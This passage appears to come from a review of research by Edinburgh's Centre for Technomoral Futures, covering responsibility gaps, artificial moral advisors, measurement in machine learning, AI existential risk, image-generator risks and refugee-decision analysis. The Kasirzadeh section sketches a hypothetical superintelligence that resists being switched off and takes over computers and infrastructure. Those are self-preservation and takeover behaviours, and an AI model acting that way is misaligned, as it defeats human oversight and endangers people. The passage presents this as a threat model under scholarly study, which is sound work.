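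Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), are more cautious about whether gaps exist. They argue that philosophers have made little progress on the question because of an older disagreement about what makes someone responsible. Some think a person must *be* responsible, usually by having enough knowledge and control, before anyone can rightly hold them responsible. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 gave a central place to attitudes such as resentment. They think our practice of *holding* one another responsible makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon sort seven philosophers this way.

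| What comes first | AI creates a gap | AI creates no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible | nobody | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

Different starting points lead to different conclusions about responsibility for the patient's misdiagnosis. Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons would suggest that nobody controlled the diagnosis, so nobody is responsible for it. Johannes Himmelreich would probably reply that the hospital is responsible because it controlled the *risk* of a wrong diagnosis. For Mark Coeckelbergh, responsibility depends on the relationship between the patient and the people behind the system.

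Each side also has a problem with ordinary people's reactions. Toddlers wouldn't become responsible if everyone started blaming them, so philosophers who put holding responsible first usually add that the blame has to be fitting. Experiments show that people do blame robots, so these philosophers have to explain why that blame isn't fitting or accept that robots might be responsible. Those who put being responsible first can call the reaction a mistake, but they still have to show why it is one.

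Vallor and Vierkant come close to filling the empty box in the table. Like Strawson, they start from our practices, yet they believe AI makes a real gap worse. Oimann and Tollon could answer that this is a different gap, since it doesn't come from missing knowledge or control. The two pairs still disagree on substance. Oimann and Tollon think the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology, while Vallor and Vierkant hold that each time a company automates another part of a decision, it can open a gap where none existed.

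Ganesh's radiology study differs from both. The danger of the crumple zone is that clinicians take responsibility for things they neither understand nor control, and Vallor and Vierkant call understanding and control "red herrings". Yet both matter a good deal to whether it is *fair* to make a particular doctor answer. A hospital can, however, appoint someone to monitor its tools without settling the dispute about being responsible and holding someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon complain that philosophers have mostly discussed weapons and cars, and only in general terms. They ask for concrete cases, and Ganesh's interviews provide some.

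Tollon's post on the national programme ended in 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Fabio Tollon* page now describes Tollon as a teaching fellow in philosophy, with research positions at Stellenbosch and Pretoria in South Africa.

### Yuxin Liu on moral advice from machines

Yuxin Liu studied artificial moral advisors, software that would help people make moral decisions. In the version that the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018, users enter their own moral criteria and the software works out what those criteria imply, faster than a person could. Vallor and the psychologist Adam Moore supervised Liu's doctorate, according to the Centre's *Navigating the Complexities of Artificial Moral Advisors*.

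In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), which Jamie Webb co-wrote, Liu, Moore and colleagues draw on moral psychology to raise objections to software that gives moral advice. Earlier critics had concentrated on the values entered into the software, because people disagree about values, principles conflict, and a person's values change. Liu and colleagues add that the software wouldn't process those values as a human mind does. For example, someone might enter "be honest" and "be kind", then ask whether to tell a dying relative about a family quarrel. People often judge such cases partly by feeling, and may give the two principles different weights from those they entered a week earlier.

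The user also has to decide whether to follow the advice, which is a moral judgement open to the same biases that the advisor was supposed to correct. A user might follow it only when it's convenient, ignore it for lack of motivation, or obey it without thinking. Whether obedience would count as moral improvement depends on one's ethical theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, could accept it, but a Kantian would ask whether the user was still making up their own mind. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about specialised advisors for doctors. That seems reasonable, because medicine already has agreed principles and doctors are used to asking colleagues for advice, though Webb's worry about decisions that nobody can explain would apply there too.

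Liu and Moore (2025) then tested one of these biases in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, which reports three studies with 804 participants in total. They pre-registered all three, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants read short stories about LGBTQ+ rights or environmental protection in which an AI system had found a statistical anomaly that might point to human prejudice. Liu and Moore gave the stories either a liberal or a conservative framing. Participants then rated how willing they were to act on the AI's verdict, how far they trusted it, and how fair they found its procedure and outcome.

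People who liked AI in general tended to judge the verdicts more favourably. Their judgements also depended on their politics and on how well their politics matched the story. Liu and Moore conclude that AI may not make a good mediator in moral disputes, since each side's view of the machine depends partly on whether its verdict suits them. The studies used invented stories, and people who said they would act on a verdict might not do so in practice. Both topics also divide left from right, so the effect might be smaller in a less political dispute, such as one about a parking fine.

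Liu's later experiments also examine responsibility for good deeds. A 2024 conference poster in Liu's list of talks reports that people accept artificial moral advisors but see those who use them as less responsible for the good they do. If that holds up, AI could reduce the credit people get as well as the blame. The list, which runs to July 2025, also includes a working paper comparing how people change their beliefs after advice from humans and from AI. It doesn't mention a post after the doctorate.

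### Alexander Mussgnug on prediction and measurement

One of Ganesh's radiologists asked "who's the gold standard?", wondering how anyone could evaluate a diagnostic tool when even the experts might have missed something. Alexander Mussgnug had raised a more general form of this problem in *The predictive reframing of machine learning applications* (2022). Machine learning developers call almost everything their models do "prediction", even when the models aren't estimating anything in the future. Mussgnug argues that calling a measurement a prediction can hide its flaws.

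The paper's main example is poverty. Surveying households is slow and expensive, so researchers train models to estimate poverty from cheaper data. Suppose a survey measures wealth by counting possessions such as metal roofs and motorbikes, and a model learns to match its results from satellite images. If the task is prediction, the model succeeds when it gives the same figures as the survey. But a family can have a metal roof and too little to eat. A model that matched the survey perfectly would underestimate that family's poverty just as the survey does, and an aid agency that relied on the model could overlook the family.

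Calling the task prediction therefore lets developers report an accurate model and leave the hardest question, whether the survey captured poverty, to someone else. Mussgnug would rather treat such a model as a measuring instrument that the machine-learning process calibrates. Its makers would then have to say what it measures and defend that choice. The Optum software that Webb and colleagues discussed fits this argument, since it measured patients' need for care by past spending.

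The habit Mussgnug describes affects which errors get attention. Testing a model against the survey's figures can show that its output differs from them, but not that both are wrong. A new name won't make anyone careful, and a conscientious developer can question the survey while still talking about prediction.

*Convenience AI*, which Mussgnug wrote with the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli, examines scientists' use of AI mainly to save time and effort on tasks they find dull. Mussgnug and Leonelli accept that this can free up resources and make new kinds of research possible. But they worry that scientists may stop examining the steps they automate, and that some of the dull work made the evidence reliable. In poverty research, again, visiting households is tedious, but an interviewer might notice that the family with the metal roof has no food in the house.

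Mussgnug spent 2025–26 at Stanford and at Apple University, the company's internal training arm. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Farewell to our Departing Postdoctoral Fellows 2025-26* describes Mussgnug's current interests as AI in science and how measurements of AI shape policy. It gives next steps for the other four departing fellows, but not for Mussgnug.

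## AI risk, asylum law and public participation: research from 2022

Atoosa Kasirzadeh came to the centre as a Chancellor's Fellow in January 2022 and stayed until June 2024. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *New Chancellor's Fellow appointed to Centre for Technomoral Futures*, Kasirzadeh had a doctorate in applied mathematics from Montreal and was about to receive a second, in the philosophy of science and technology, from Toronto. The Centre for Technomoral Futures says Kasirzadeh had also held a research post at the AI company DeepMind.

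### Atoosa Kasirzadeh on two routes to catastrophe

People who worry about AI have often worked in separate groups. Some study harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Others study existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or declines beyond recovery. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the harms the first group studies could build up into an existential catastrophe.

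The best-known account of existential risk from AI involves a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. In an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, someone tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. High intelligence doesn't guarantee a sensible goal, so the system may pursue this one without limit. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It takes over computers, which makes it better at taking over factories and power stations, and each gain makes it harder to stop. Kasirzadeh calls this the *decisive* hypothesis, because a single abrupt event with a single cause ruins humanity's future.

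According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage. Fake videos might make people doubt true news, while automated trading makes markets less stable. At first each problem stays mostly in its own part of society. Then the problems make one another worse, since people who trust nobody are hard to reassure when markets fall. Society gradually loses its ability to recover from shocks, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

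Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

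One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected than today's, so a modern collapse could spread everywhere. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

The reply makes a global collapse more plausible, but an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent. Covid is a poor example of permanent damage, because most economies recovered within a few years. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would still have books, tools and farmland, so the argument needs a reason why they could never rebuild. A nuclear or biological war might prevent them from rebuilding, but then the weapons would cause much of the damage that the hypothesis attributes to accumulated harms.

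The scenario also blurs the distinction a little, because a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents is itself a sudden, enormous event. Kasirzadeh could answer that a healthier society would get through the blackout. Researchers could study that claim about resilience with computer simulations, as the paper recommends. The paper doesn't estimate a probability for either route, though Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative one less plausible.

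Kasirzadeh's practical advice is still fairly sound despite these doubts. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she suggests central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she suggests many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. A government could justify most of this monitoring by the ordinary harms alone.

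Kasirzadeh moved from Edinburgh to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and also won an AI2050 fellowship for research on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with appropriate human values. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funds the fellowship.

### Charlotte Bird on image generators

Charlotte Bird, a PhD fellow, studies the ethics of AI in creative work. In *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) catalogued the more immediate risks of software that turns written descriptions into pictures, such as DALL-E and Midjourney. They started from eight papers and searched by hand for more. For each risk, they recorded whom it could hurt and whether researchers had found evidence of it or only predicted it.

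They identified 22 risks in three categories.

| Category | Risks | Risks with evidence by 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and exclusion | 9 | 6 | racial bias, loss of work for artists |
| Harmful misuse | 6 | 4 | sexual images, copyright infringement |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7 | 5 | copying a person's likeness, political instability |

Robert Wolfe and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, with prompts about children. For girls as young as 12, more than 30 per cent of the images were sexualised, while the figure for boys did not exceed 11 per cent at any age. Another study found that about 35 per cent of the images Stable Diffusion had copied from its training data carried an explicit copyright restriction.

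Three of the 22 risks were only predictions in 2023: violent or taboo content, fraud, and misunderstandings between cultures. Bird and colleagues cited neither a prediction nor evidence for another four, including psychological harm to workers who check a model's output before its release.

Some of the predictions on the list have since come true. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month, and it judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal images of child abuse. Fraud has also occurred. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about $25m after a video call with fake versions of colleagues, although that fraud used video rather than still pictures. The evidence on political instability is weaker. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute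 found no sign that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of the 2024 American presidential election, but they had little data.

The total of 22 risks matters little because it depends on how they are grouped. Bird and colleagues count artists' lost work and job replacement separately, for instance, but someone else could reasonably merge them. The catalogue doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity. It is more useful for showing who gets overlooked, such as sex workers whose pictures end up in training data without their consent. It also explains the problems with some remedies. Letting artists opt out of training helps only those who know a company is using their work, and filtering offensive pictures out of the data can worsen a model's biases.

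### Claire Barale on refugee decisions

Claire Barale's doctorate in informatics examined how software that processes language could help lawyers prepare for asylum hearings in Canada, where the Immigration and Refugee Board decides whether asylum seekers qualify as refugees. Lawyers prepare by looking for past cases that resemble their client's, which takes a long time, and many of them work for legal aid or charities.

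The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Information Extraction and Reasoning in Legal Texts* gives the project's dates as October 2021 to September 2025. Barale won a best paper award at the doctoral consortium of a 2023 conference on AI and law, and a Bloomberg fellowship that started the same year.

#### The 2023 dataset

For *Automated Refugee Case Analysis* (2023), Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta collected 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. Three refugee lawyers helped them choose 19 kinds of information to extract, including the claimant's nationality, the evidence and the reasons for the outcome. The researchers labelled 346 cover pages and 2,436 sentences by hand, then used most of these to train several models to extract the same kinds of information from new text. A lawyer could then search for cases such as those of Iranian claimants whose credibility the decision-maker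 had doubted.

Later that year, *AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023) made the collection a public dataset and added more labels and a retrained model. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses items or picks out wrong ones. The first column shows the best result from any of the seven models in the earlier paper.

| Information in the main text | First paper | *AsyLex* |
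|---|---|---|
| Countries and places | 94 | 98 |
| Documents offered as evidence | 79 | 85 |
| Remarks on the claimant's credibility | 62 | 79 |
| Reasons for the decision | 54 | 70 |
| Legislation | 58 | 56 |
| Legal grounds | not tested | 50 |

The models were good at finding places but much worse at finding the law and the reasoning, which a lawyer would probably care about most. Some of the errors occurred because the software that divided the text into sentences treated the full stop in "v." as the end of a sentence, which split case names into pieces.

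Barale and colleagues also tried to predict whether a claimant had won, using only facts from the cover page such as the date, the city and the type of hearing. The most accurate model was right 74.79 per cent of the time. Always predicting "rejected" would have been right 72.36 per cent of the time, so the model got only about 120 more cases right in a test of 5,046. Another model scored 99.34 per cent, but it was given the sentences that announced the result. The researchers said they did not intend the predictions to be used to automate decisions.

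Where the software could identify the tribunal, 92 per cent of the decisions were appeals, mostly from people who had already lost once, so the 72 per cent figure isn't the rejection rate for refugee claims in general.

These results are now dated. The models of 2023 needed thousands of hand-made labels to identify a claimant's nationality, but by October 2026 researchers could have an AI do most of the reading. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) uses this approach on tens of thousands of Canadian refugee decisions to find out how common late claims are and how they fare at each level of the system. Its data, code and checks are public, which matters because nobody is likely to reread so many decisions by hand.

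#### What statistics can show about fairness

Reading the decisions better doesn't settle what the patterns in them mean, a problem Barale had also hoped to help with. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Claire's Journey*, the project examined whether machine learning could reduce the influence of outside factors on people who decide refugee claims. Doing so requires recognising improper influence in the data.

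In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) doubt that the usual statistical methods can assess fairness in legal decisions. They tried three methods on the Canadian asylum decisions. One looked for case features associated with particular outcomes, another grouped decisions with similar wording or meaning, and the third predicted outcomes. The methods gave different and sometimes contradictory results. The predictions often relied on the circumstances and procedure of a case instead of its legal features, and the groupings failed to capture the legal reasoning.

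Barale and colleagues conclude that consistent outcomes are not necessarily fair. A tribunal that misread the law and rejected every claimant from one country would be deciding consistently but wrongly. Another might accept one woman and reject her neighbour because only the neighbour's story had changed between interviews. A statistical test that compared their age, sex and nationality would flag a difference that may have been justified.

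Kim could check a model's decisions against borrowers' repayment records, but the board rarely learns whether a person it rejected was in danger. Without that information, nobody can calculate how many genuine refugees it turned away or compare the figure between groups.

In a French study from the following month, *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) puts more trust in prediction. The study used 18,937 appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and a general model on rulings from many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85, against 82.63 for the general model, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Zambrano takes this as evidence that the outcome depends partly on the judge.

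That may well be true, but the comparison is imperfect. The French courts placed 67 per cent of the children with their mothers, and a judge who almost always did so would be easy to predict. Judges in different towns may also hear different kinds of case. A fairer test would give the same files to several judges, but Zambrano says this has proved impractical because judges tend to take offence at the idea.

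Statistics are still useful under Barale's argument. If claimants with similar stories did much better before one board member than another, someone should read the files, even though the numbers wouldn't show which member was right. Barale and colleagues want evaluators to consider legal reasoning and the institution as well as the data. That takes a lot of work, and statistics could at least help them decide where to start.

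### Public dialogue, stereotypes and facial expressions

Iñaki Goñi, one of the matching fellows, studies how the design of a public dialogue about new technology affects what people say and conclude. In 2025 Goñi argued that researchers on deliberative democracy and scholars of science and technology should talk to each other more. Researchers on deliberative democracy study how citizens discuss a question and reach a decision, and they increasingly look to software to moderate or summarise large discussions. Scholars of science and technology could warn them that such tools shape a debate. For example, a program that groups similar comments might drop an unusual objection that deserved consideration.

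Goñi thinks the second group also has something to learn. It often calls for the public to have a say in technology, but could draw more on democratic theory to explain what makes participation worthwhile. This would help with Noteboom's proposal that students share in decisions about their data, since a badly designed meeting could leave students as resigned as before.

Zeerak Talat, a Chancellor's Fellow since November 2024, works on the social effects of language technology. Talat was one of more than 50 researchers who produced *SHADES* (2025), a collection of stereotypes from around the world that the team translated into 16 languages to test language models. The models reproduced stereotypes in every language, though the problem was much worse in some models and languages than in others. A company that tests its product only in English could miss prejudice that people using other languages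 will see. The collection can't show how often models give such answers in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts to elicit stereotypes.

Benedetta Catanzariti, an affiliate, wrote a doctoral thesis, *Seeing Affect*, about software meant to recognise emotions from facial expressions. Psychologists disagree about whether a face reliably reveals what someone feels. Catanzariti interviewed developers in universities and companies, along with people who label the training pictures. Many developers said they took no side in the psychologists' dispute. But someone still had to decide whether a particular face was "angry" or "concentrating", and the software was trained on that decision as if it were fact. Catanzariti argues that the developers' claim of neutrality makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the result. Mussgnug criticises poverty models on similar grounds.

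Sam Bennett did postdoctoral work with the Data for Children Collaborative, a partnership between the university, UNICEF and the Scottish Government.

### Other PhD fellows

Everyone below was on the Centre for Technomoral Futures' list of PhD fellows in February 2026. This is their latest confirmed status, but the list also includes some former students. The most recent additions, Jyotirupa and Vasilisa, are listed by first name only.

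| Fellow | Subject |
|---|---|
| Yiping Cao | The role and effects of technology driven by big data |
| Elisa Cardamone | Digital devices and services that respond to older people's hopes and fears |
| Martin Disley | Methods from art and adversarial computing for examining generative AI |
| Meenakshi Mani | How engineers think about and build AI for education |
| Alice Ross | How people's identity, audience and aims affect the way they speak to computers |
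| Sasha Lee Smit | Whether machine learning makes health care more or less just in how it treats people's knowledge |
| Harry Weir-McAndrew | Moral skill, and what happens to it when companies shield decision-makers from other people's reactions |
| Han-Ju (Emma) Yang | The adoption of technology by Scottish social enterprises |
| Andrew S. Zelny | Technology, psychology and the development of moral character |
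| Jyotirupa | How welfare recipients in India feel about sharing data with the state, especially on reproductive and maternal health |
| Vasilisa | Ethical problems of generative AI for languages with little digital text |
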